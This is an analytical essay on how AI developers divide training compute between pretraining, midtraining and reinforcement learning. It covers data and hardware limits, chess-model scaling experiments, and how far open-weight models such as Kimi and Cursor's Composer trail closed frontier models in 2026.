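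### What could slow pretraining down?

The supply of text is the constraint on pretraining that more money does least to relieve. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion active weights uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 100 trillion tokens once. To use ten times as much compute, the developer has to find ten times as much text, make the model ten times larger, or train on the same text ten times. The last two options use the extra compute, but the model learns less than it would from new text of the same quality.

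Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, show why running out of data would slow pretraining progress. They combined published training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on each combination. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the data gains came from scraping more of the internet, and some from filtering it better. Neither can continue indefinitely, because there is only so much internet text to scrape, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far.

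The experiment went up to only 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in a frontier run. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think the experiment understates the benefit of research on model design, which has mainly made larger training runs possible. They didn't test synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely, and consider its value a crucial open question. If rewritten text and generated reasoning work as well as new text, the shortage may not matter much.

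**Chips and power** limit growth less severely. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But training competes with paying customers for computing power, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. AI companies could still buy a somewhat larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for 20–30% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, so even taking all of it would give them only three to five times as much.

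Developers have also been making training runs longer, which has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI warns that runs could stop getting longer around 2027, because if a run is too long, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Training compute would then grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

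Money isn't yet an obvious obstacle for the two leading companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If training costs kept growing fivefold a year, they would still eventually exceed revenue.

Companies may also slow down by choice. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. Pachocki has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a temporary freeze on loss but consider it weaker than other ways to slow AI development, partly because companies could game it. Kaplan says a company could get around such a limit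 by including next-token prediction in the RL stage. That would be pretraining under another name, so we would learn little from the limit about what RL can do alone.

### What better methods can offset

Slower growth in pretraining compute doesn't necessarily slow improvement in base models, because better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of this reduction, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year.

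Taking the lower figure, suppose methods become three times as efficient each year while training compute grows fivefold. Together, these are equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute each year, or a tenfold increase every 10 months. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, the equivalent of a tenfold increase would take 25 months. Pretraining would still improve, at about 40% of its former speed on a logarithmic scale.

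The estimates may not hold if compute stopped growing, since developers need compute to test new methods, and some improvements help only in larger models. But individual developers have recently made gains far larger than these averages. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, a coding company with far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, matched DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. A run ten times larger beat every open base model Magic tested. These results are for prediction loss, so they don't show whether RL works as well on Magic's models as on DeepSeek's.

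### Where pretraining compute stands in 2026

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If RL accounted for half of that, pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold per year since Grok 4's release, it would now be close to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Anthropic's recent runs were far smaller. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026 includes RL. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for larger exceptions, and guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov expects the postponed run to begin in January 2027 and to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This agrees with You's 2025 forecast that pretraining runs of 10²⁷ FLOP wouldn't arrive until 2027.

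On these figures, the largest runs have already fallen behind the old trend, although OpenAI and Google may have trained larger models without disclosing it. Yet base models improved unusually quickly in the same period. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in methods, and thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

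### When would a slowdown bind?

A slowdown in pretraining compute would hold reasoning models back only if methods and synthetic data failed to make up for it. That is not happening in 2026. The shortage of text could change this, since it would affect both the size of useful training runs and the largest source of efficiency gains so far, at least in small models. Hardware limits would probably arrive gradually, from about 2027 or 2028, when developers can no longer gain much from longer runs.

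If base models did stop improving, RL compute would have to grow at roughly the rates in the second table above. On Ord's figures, a developer would get the equivalent of three times more inference every 17 to 30 months, instead of every four months. If better algorithms have doubled the slope since o3, each tenfold increase in RL compute would be worth ten times more inference, and the slowdown would be about half as severe. Progress would continue in either case, but the compute needed would be closer to what the soft ceiling predicts.

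A pretraining freeze today might not affect released models until late 2027, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models with lower losses than any they sell, and RL may not yet have reached the limits of those models. Scores on tests of obscure facts would probably stall first, since RL adds so little there, followed by performance on work that developers can't check automatically. Progress in mathematics and coding would slow last, so a company that judged its progress by those scores could miss the early signs.

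## How should a training budget be divided?

On OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a roughly constant number of points. If that pattern holds, a developer with a fixed compute budget who raises RL's share from 10% to 30% gets about 48% of the gain from a tenfold increase, because the base-10 logarithm of 3 is about 0.48. Pretraining's share falls from 90% to 70%, so the base model gets 22% less compute. Raising RL's share again, from 30% to 90%, would bring the same gain but cut pretraining from 70% of the budget to 10%, a seventh of what it had.

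Whether the 22% cut is worthwhile depends on how much it harms the base model and whether a weaker base also learns more slowly from RL. Measuring this takes many training runs that vary both pretraining and RL, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. The most systematic study so far used small models that play chess.

### Training chess models from scratch

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the usual stages of training on a small scale in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games from Lichess. Each move takes four tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 81.

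Next they fine-tuned the models on reasoning written entirely in chess moves. Each example listed several ways a position might continue and ended with the best one. Finally, they ran RL on puzzles with exactly one correct line of play. The reward was 1 if the model found every move in the line and 0 otherwise.

They ran this RL on 36 pretrained models, covering four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights) and a range of pretraining budgets for each size. To compare the stages, they counted six FLOP per weight for each pretraining token and ten for each rollout token: two to generate it, two to compare the model with its starting point for the KL penalty, and six to train on it.

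### A law with two parts

The results fit a simple equation:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$R$ is the share of moderately hard puzzles that a model solves on its first attempt, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute used for RL. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, which Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ FLOP. When $C_{\text{RL}}$ equals $C_{\text{ref}}$, the bracket is zero and the success rate is $f(L)$, which depends only on the pretraining loss $L$. On the fitted curve, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises this success rate from 14% to 24%.

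The other function, $g(N,T)$, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute for a model with $N$ weights pretrained on $T$ tokens. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens raises this gain by about 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and having ten times as many weights raises it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Pretraining therefore raises the level a model reaches and also makes further RL more productive.

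Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss predicted success better after a lot of RL than after a little. As RL compute increased from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP, the rank correlation between loss and success rose from 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 would mean that the model with the lower loss always did better. They compared models trained by the same method with equal amounts of RL. Their result is compatible with OpenAI's record, in which GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and very different scores, because o1 had far more training in reasoning. Loss can be an excellent guide to which base model will benefit more from a given RL run even if it is a poor guide to how capable a finished model is.

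The equation was accurate to within about 2 percentage points on runs that the team had left out of the fit. When they left out every run of the largest model, the typical error grew to nearly 5 points.

Only the 20-million-weight models were trained with RL for long enough to start levelling off. The team estimated the ceiling each of these ten runs would approach if RL continued indefinitely, and the estimates ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher estimated ceilings, and a linear fit to pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. This is unusually direct evidence that better pretraining raises the level at which RL stops helping, although it comes from a single model size and one RL method.

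### The best share for RL

For the 20-million-weight model, RL's share of compute in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At small budgets, the base model was so weak that extra RL couldn't make up for less pretraining.

Shen and colleagues then used the equation to search for the best split at budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. Larger models become the best choice as the budget grows. RL's best share was about 20% when the 50-million-weight model became the best choice, and about 28% when the 680-million-weight model did. These percentages were calculated from the fitted equation, not measured directly.

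The shape of the equation partly explains why RL's share rises. Each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, so the value of one extra FLOP falls in proportion to the RL compute already used. The value of an extra FLOP of pretraining falls faster, because the loss approaches a floor. RL's share will therefore grow under any equation in which RL gains continue forever while pretraining gains approach a limit. The measured rise for the 20-million-weight model is more convincing, since it doesn't depend on the equation.

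Predicted success barely changed near the best split, so a developer that missed it by a few percentage points would lose almost nothing. Planning for RL didn't noticeably change how developers should divide pretraining compute between a larger model and more tokens.

### More correct answers, but not more coverage

The case for RL is weaker if a developer wants a model to solve a puzzle at least once in several attempts. RL improved pass@16 for the smallest model, but it barely changed pass@16 for the larger ones and sometimes lowered it. More pretraining was often a better use of the same compute, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up with RL-trained models given many attempts.

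In chess, the team could see why by measuring the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the 50-million-weight model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles. In one example, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After RL, the right move had the highest probability, but a different wrong move also had a substantial probability.

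Uniform sharpening would have strengthened every move the model already favoured in the same way. The best version of that rule accounted for only about 17% of the change between the fine-tuned model and the RL-trained one, so RL did more than sharpen in the chess experiments. However, a correct move that starts with a probability just under 5% isn't really outside the model's reach, because even at 4% it would turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. The chess results are therefore weaker evidence of entirely new solutions than the factory puzzles that Qwen3-4B had failed 12,800 times.

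After RL, the models also considered more alternatives at each move and chose better among them, but they did not look further ahead.

### Would the same split work for language models?

Shen and colleagues tested part of the result on mathematics. They pretrained a language model with about 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions of it, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions with a lower loss did better after RL, and versions trained on more tokens improved faster during it, which supports both parts of the equation. But the team used only one model size and did not search for the best split, so the 20% and 28% figures still come only from chess.

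There are two reasons to expect different figures for language. First, the part of the loss that comes from limited data shrinks with the number of tokens as $T^{-0.68}$ in chess, compared with about $T^{-0.28}$ in an earlier estimate for language. Cutting the tokens by 22% would therefore raise that part of the loss by 19% in chess but only 7% in language, which on its own suggests that a language developer could give RL a larger share. Second, a language model also learns facts in pretraining that RL can't easily replace, which is a reason to give RL a smaller share.

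The largest budget in the analysis was also only 10²¹ FLOP, while a frontier model takes around 10²⁶, or 100,000 times as much. The equation puts no upper limit on RL's gains, so at a large enough budget it would predict that a model solves more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as predictions for language models. The analysis is more useful to a large developer as a reason to expect the best share to change with the budget, and to measure that share with smaller runs of its own.

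### Where RL levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a curve that does have an upper limit:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start of RL, and $R_C$ is the rate after compute $C$. $A$ is the asymptote, the success rate the model approaches as RL continues. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the success rate rises. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, $R_C$ follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. The chess equation approximates the middle of such a curve with a straight line.

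The value of more RL depends heavily on where a run lies on the curve. With $B = 2$, close to some of the values that Khatri and colleagues measured, a tenfold increase in compute centred on the midpoint takes a model from 9% to 91% of its total gain. The next tenfold increase adds less than 9 percentage points. A developer who has reached 91% would do better to improve the base model, the training method or the problems.

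The curve also made RL more predictable. The team trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. A developer could use such a fit to abandon an unpromising run early, or to test several methods with little compute before committing to one.

The asymptote, which looks like a ceiling, depends on the training method as well as the base model. In one comparison, doing the final layer's calculations at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% with the same base. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. A larger base model had a much higher asymptote and overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute, not counting the extra compute used to pretrain it. RL can also plateau because of a flaw in the training method, so a plateau alone doesn't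 show that a developer needs a better base model.

Khatri and colleagues measured average success on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the asymptote doesn't measure pass@k or performance on other kinds of tasks.

### How many attempts at each problem?

A developer also has to decide how to spend the compute it has set aside for RL. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divided the total number of rollouts into three factors:

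$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

$B_p$ is the number of problems in each batch, $n$ is the number of attempts at each problem, and $M$ is the number of updates to the model. With a fixed budget, doubling the attempts per problem means halving either the number of updates or the number of problems in each batch.

A larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a success. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success rises from 8% with 8 attempts to 99% with 512. But the same training budget allows far fewer updates with groups of 512.

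In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. It reached 512 on problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time. It levelled off sooner on problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time, even though hard problems seem to need more attempts. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups of attempts waste compute on problems the model still can't solve, and that this compute could go to more updates on problems it has begun to solve.

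The extra attempts mainly helped the model succeed every time on the easier problems, while on the harder ones they increased coverage, meaning that the model solved more problems at least once. For problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, larger groups of attempts improved coverage but lowered average success. A developer that judges RL by its average score might therefore choose settings that suppress the gains most relevant to the ceiling.

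Problems in a batch can interfere with one another, because an update that helps with one may make the model worse at another. More attempts per problem made progress more even across problems. The number of problems per batch mattered less than the number of attempts or the mix of easy and hard problems, provided it was large enough to keep training stable. A model trained only on problems it had never solved got much worse at easy ones. Adding easy problems largely prevented this and slowed its progress on the hard ones only slightly.

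### Putting some of the budget into midtraining

Midtraining, on text close to the tasks that RL will use, gives a developer a third option.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, compared midtraining with RL at equal compute. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on artificial arithmetic story problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then used a fixed compute budget to train it on problems with 11 to 14 operations, using midtraining on worked solutions, RL, or a mix of both. They estimated that RL on one problem, with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, takes as much compute as midtraining on 20,480 tokens.

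The best division depended on how long the problems were that the developer wanted the model to solve. On new stories with 11 to 14 operations, the model's first-attempt success rate was highest when 80% of the budget went to midtraining and 20% to RL. On stories with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, the model did better with most of the budget in RL, though RL with some midtraining still beat RL alone by 10.8%. Worked solutions taught the model to solve problems of the length they covered, and RL was better at extending that skill to longer ones.

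In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often pretraining included very simple problems set in a different kind of story. At the same budget, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting when these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested midtraining on real language models. When the team applied RL directly to Llama-3.2-3B, it tended to answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Qwen2.5-3B improved steadily under the same training. The team then midtrained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion that included more worked problems. After RL, the best version matched Qwen2.5-3B.

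Gandhi and colleagues had closed a similar gap on the Countdown game with a small set of examples. Wang's team needed much more data to match Qwen across mathematics. By Zhang's way of counting, 400 steps of RL in Wang's experiments would use no more compute than about 11 billion tokens of midtraining, a twentieth of the midtraining the team did. So a developer can repair a base model that responds badly to RL, but the repair may take far more compute than the RL itself.

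Wang and colleagues also ran RL on versions of Llama that had received 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of midtraining. The versions with 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the one with 100 billion did better afterwards. A developer who compared only the base models' benchmark scores would have missed this difference. The quality of the text also mattered. Llama improved greatly under RL after midtraining on 20 billion tokens from one collection of mathematical web pages, but the same amount from another collection made little difference.

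In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found similar benefits in seven base models with 3 to 24 billion weights. RL alone left most of them close to zero on the AIME. With about 27 billion tokens of midtraining before RL, their average across six tests of mathematics, code and science rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. For these models, the choice of midtraining data affected the results of RL more than the choice of RL problems did. Including science in the midtraining data increased the gain from RL on GPQA Diamond by 17 to 28 points, while changing the mix of RL problems made a difference of less than 2 points.

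Some of these gains may come from stronger models. For the version that matched Qwen, Wang and colleagues used data that included reasoning from DeepSeek's models, which had already been trained with RL. Training on such data is a form of distillation, which isn't available to a developer trying to surpass every existing model.

Midtraining can help even when models generate the training data themselves. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models that first trained on such data averaged 48.1% pass@64 after RL, against 44.2% with RL alone. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes using RL during midtraining, and reports that more of this RL generally led to higher rewards in the later RL stage. If developers adopt that approach, it will become harder to separate the budget into stages.

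The evidence for agents is thinner. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model with 100 billion tokens of midtraining led its counterpart on SWE-bench Verified by 2 points after fine-tuning and by 2.6 points after 20 steps of RL. Twenty steps are too few to show whether midtraining would have increased the gains from a full RL run.

### What developers have spent

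Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, and the figures they do publish are hard to compare. The table shows the available figures as percentages of both total compute and pretraining compute, since 20% of the total is the same as 25% of pretraining.

| Model | RL or post-training relative to pretraining | Share of the combined total | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
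| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.75% | 3.6% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Over 10% | Over 9% | Cost |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100% | About 50% | Unclear |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Over 100% | Over 50% | Compute |
| Chess, 50 million weights | About 25% | 20% | FLOP |
| Chess, 680 million weights | About 39% | 28% | FLOP |

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours to pretrain and only 5,000 to post-train. R1-Zero started from the same base model, and Khatri and colleagues put its RL at 100,000 GPU-hours. The figures for V3.2 and Composer 1.5, a model from the coding company Cursor, are less certain because they are reported second-hand here. The Grok 4 figure is Ord's reading of a launch chart.

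DeepSeek spent less on RL than the chess percentages would suggest, and xAI and Cursor spent more, but those percentages don't carry over to models of this size. Developers also often reuse a base model. Once DeepSeek had paid for V3's pretraining, it only had to decide whether more RL on that base was worth its cost. If a developer runs RL three times on one base, and each run costs 10% as much as pretraining did, the total is 30% of the pretraining cost, though the report on each run would give 10%.

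The choice of unit can change the shares just as much. Training on existing text keeps chips busy, while generating rollouts one token at a time leaves much of their capacity idle. Suppose RL accounts for 20% of a model's FLOP, and chips run at 40% of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 10% in RL. RL then takes half the chip-hours. The chess runs were even less efficient. Shen and colleagues needed about 160 hours on Nvidia H200 chips for 2,000 steps of RL on the 50-million-weight model. Even if every rollout reached the maximum length, the training used only about 1% of the arithmetic the chips could have done in that time. Very small models are especially inefficient on large chips, so the gap should be smaller at the frontier.

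RL's share of the dollar cost can also differ from its share of FLOP. A developer may generate rollouts on older, cheaper chips, which lowers RL's share of the cost. It may also have to buy environments or pay experts to write tasks, which raises that share without adding any FLOP.

Published figures may also leave out the experiments that led to the final run. The largest run in Khatri's study took 100,000 GPU-hours, but the whole study took more than 400,000. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, gives about nine days for post-training its 32-billion-weight model. The developers ran each stage several times to find good settings, because there is less theory to guide them in RL than in pretraining. A company that budgets only for the final run will underestimate how much compute RL needs, especially on its first attempt.

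## Have developers with weaker base models caught up through reinforcement learning?

If pretraining sets only a soft ceiling, a developer with a weaker base model could reach the frontier by running more RL, but no amount of RL would be enough if the ceiling is hard. Since early 2025, several companies have come close to testing this by running RL on base models that looked weaker than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Their results are evidence about the ceiling only if those models were in fact weaker, which is hard to judge from outside the companies.

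### How strong is a base model?

Training compute is the easiest measure to estimate, but developers get very different results from the same amount. Magic, a coding company, matched DeepSeek's V4-Pro base with about one-fiftieth of the compute. That was about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so a ranking by compute would put Magic's model below GPT-3.

Loss on shared text is a better guide. Magic measured the loss of several open base models on text it had kept out of its own training data. Lower loss is better, and expressing it in bits per byte removes the effect of different tokenizers.

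| Base model | Private code | Research papers | Worked mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |

Nemotron's base is about as good as V4-Pro's on code and papers, and better on mathematics. But the finished Nemotron model solved 3.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE when Amazon (2026) tested it as a coding agent, while the best open model solved 77.9%. V4-Pro came within 2.2 months of the proprietary frontier, the smallest gap recorded in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Nemotron may work badly in the software Amazon used, though it also scored only 3% on an independently run test of office automation. Either way, a base with a low loss doesn't guarantee a capable agent. This is consistent with the ceiling hypothesis,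 which claims only that a capable agent needs a good base.

Different tests can also rank base models differently. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding company Cursor compared three open models before building its Composer 2 model. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted Cursor's private code best, with a total loss 15% below that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It was also better at tracking a file through many edits. But it answered only 68.9% of questions about programming libraries and tools correctly, compared with 83.2% for Kimi. Cursor chose Kimi, partly because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The company ignored scores on agent benchmarks because RL can change an agent's abilities so much that the earlier scores predict little.

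### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a few weeks after V3, and built both on the same base model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open model with the earliest proprietary model that had the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It reports a gap of 9.8 months for V3, the widest on record. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the same method with another Artificial Analysis index and puts R1 130 days behind, or just over four months. The comparison is rough because the indexes differ, but further training on the same base seems to have removed about half the gap. This training also took far less compute than V3's pretraining.

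However, DeepSeek's base may not have been weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI's o1 started from the same base as GPT-4o, and SemiAnalysis gives V3 94.1 points on a composite of benchmarks, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. If the two bases were equally good, R1 would be expected to approach o1 even if pretraining sets a hard ceiling. R1's progress looks more impressive on the index that places V3 9.8 months behind, where V3 was only level with Claude 3 Opus, an older model. Either way, R1 is good evidence that a second developer could quickly reproduce the gains from RL on an adequate base.

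### Cursor's two bases

Cursor trains its Composer models to write code inside its own editor. It has run a great deal of RL on two different base models, with different results.

In February 2026 Cursor released Composer 1.5, which had 20 times as much RL as Composer 1 on the same base. According to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), its post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2, which followed in March, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on text that was mostly code, and then ran RL. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint and had more training. The table shows scores on CursorBench, a set of tasks from real Cursor sessions. Version 3.1 added new kinds of problems, so the two columns aren't comparable. The later scores come from Cursor's results page.

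| Model | Base | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Earlier base | 38.0% | – |
| Composer 1.5 | Earlier base | 44.2% | – |
| Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot trained it | Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 31.9% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | – | 63.2% |
| Best closed model listed | – | 63.9% (GPT-5.4) | 72.9% (Claude Fable 5) |

Heavy RL didn't put Cursor's Composer 1.5 in the lead. The 20-fold increase in RL added 6.2 points, or about 4.8 for each tenfold increase. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored 56.5%, 12 points higher than Composer 1.5. If the trend had continued, Cursor would have needed nearly 400 times more RL to close that gap. That would be a severe soft ceiling, although the trend is estimated from only two models.

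Composer 2 then gained 17 points over Composer 1.5. Cursor changed the base, the midtraining and the RL at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the better base. But the speed of the improvement fits the view that the old base had been limiting what RL could achieve. According to the dates in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, less than eight weeks before Composer 2 appeared.

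The Kimi models are better evidence against a ceiling. Moonshot's own version of K2.5 was far behind the frontier on CursorBench. Cursor trained K2.5 further to make Composer 2.5, which came within two points of Claude Opus 4.7 (64.8%) and GPT-5.5 (64.3%). Composer 2.5 used 15,000 tokens per task, about a quarter as many as Opus, so it didn't catch up merely by reasoning for longer. According to The Decoder, Cursor said that 85% of the model's compute went into extra training and RL. If the other 15% was Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had.

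These scores favour Cursor, because it ran the tests in the same software it used to train Composer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software issues in several programming languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reported 73.0%. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, a gain of 8.6 points over Cursor's figure for Kimi but less than one point over Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7%. OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4, while Cursor's own run gave 66.5%, partly because OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks and Cursor counted them as failures. Composer 2 was therefore close to the frontier on the work Cursor cares about, and probably further behind elsewhere.

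Cursor also found that RL on Composer 2 improved both its average score and its best score over several attempts. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. The result is encouraging, but sharpening can also improve the best of a few attempts, and the crossover that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics often appeared only after dozens or hundreds of attempts.

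It is also uncertain whether Kimi's base was much weaker than those of the models Composer 2.5 matched. The Composer 2 report suggests that closed models of similar ability are probably larger than Kimi, which has 1.04 trillion weights. But Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said in June 2026 that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 all have fewer than 2 trillion, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). Others questioned how Truell could know. If he is right, Composer 2.5 caught up with models in roughly its own size class. Truell said only Anthropic had a much larger model, with about 10 trillion weights. If Claude Fable 5 is in that larger class, its lead of nearly 10 points over Composer 2.5 is what the ceiling hypothesis would predict, though Anthropic may also have run more or better RL.

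After coming this close with another company's base model, Cursor began training its own, much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Truell said at the model's announcement that scale was the only moat at this stage. In August, SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor, which Cursor (2026) presented as a way to get the compute for stronger models. Cursor would have had less reason to do this if it had expected RL on Kimi to keep working indefinitely. But it could also have wanted independence from Moonshot, and it can use a larger compute budget for more RL as well as more pretraining.

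### The gap in December 2026

Moonshot has also moved to a larger base. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz, or 2.7 times as many as K2.5. Magic cites Moonshot's report on K3 as indicating that pretraining was 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. According to Raschka, K3 was 95 days behind the best public closed models at its release. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

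On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337 on the index Raschka uses. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The 93-day gap had grown by 29 days since November only because no better open model had come out in that time, so any such figure depends on the date of measurement. It also leaves out unreleased models.

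Other estimates are a little higher. Epoch AI finds that open models have been four months and 8 ECI points behind on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's measure of task length, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

A developer that had hit a hard ceiling would fall further behind every month. Open-weight developers as a group have not fallen further behind, but they have also kept improving their base models. Moonshot's progress from K2.5 to K3 is therefore weak evidence about what RL can do with an unchanged base model, though it does show that a developer can start with a weaker base and replace it within months.

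Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights that Amazon released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, so a shortage of money or chips probably doesn't explain the delay. Building a strong base model and running RL well both take experience that a newcomer can't simply buy.

### Is the gap mainly in knowledge?

If pretraining limits knowledge more than skill, developers with weaker base models should come closest to catching up in coding and mathematics and remain further behind in fields that require broad knowledge. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale fitted this pattern in late 2025, but Amazon's results a year later did not. This table compares the best scores for open and closed models from Amazon's announcement, some of which come from independently run leaderboards.

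| Test | Type of work | Best open | Best closed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Adding software features | 77.9 | 75.2 | Open ahead by 2.7 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 89.0 | 90.8 | 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 63.3 | 65.2 | 1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office automation | 73.3 | 76.4 | 3.1 |
| AI SWE | Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 19.9 |
| FrontierML | Machine learning | 29.6 | 57.5 | 27.9 |
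| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 35.7 | 70.2 | 34.5 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon's longest private tasks | 20.5 | 72.6 | 52.1 |

The widest gap and the only open lead are both on agentic tasks from Amazon's coding-focused comparison, so the difference between coding and other subjects can't explain the pattern. The length of the tasks probably matters more. On the simple formula for long tasks, success rates of 20.5% and 72.6% correspond to a fivefold difference in the error rate per step, however many steps there are. Scientific computing needs specialist knowledge, so part of that gap could come from pretraining. But open models nearly match closed ones on professional tasks, which also draw on many fields. (Even Nemotron scored 78.7 on those, so the test may no longer separate strong models well.)

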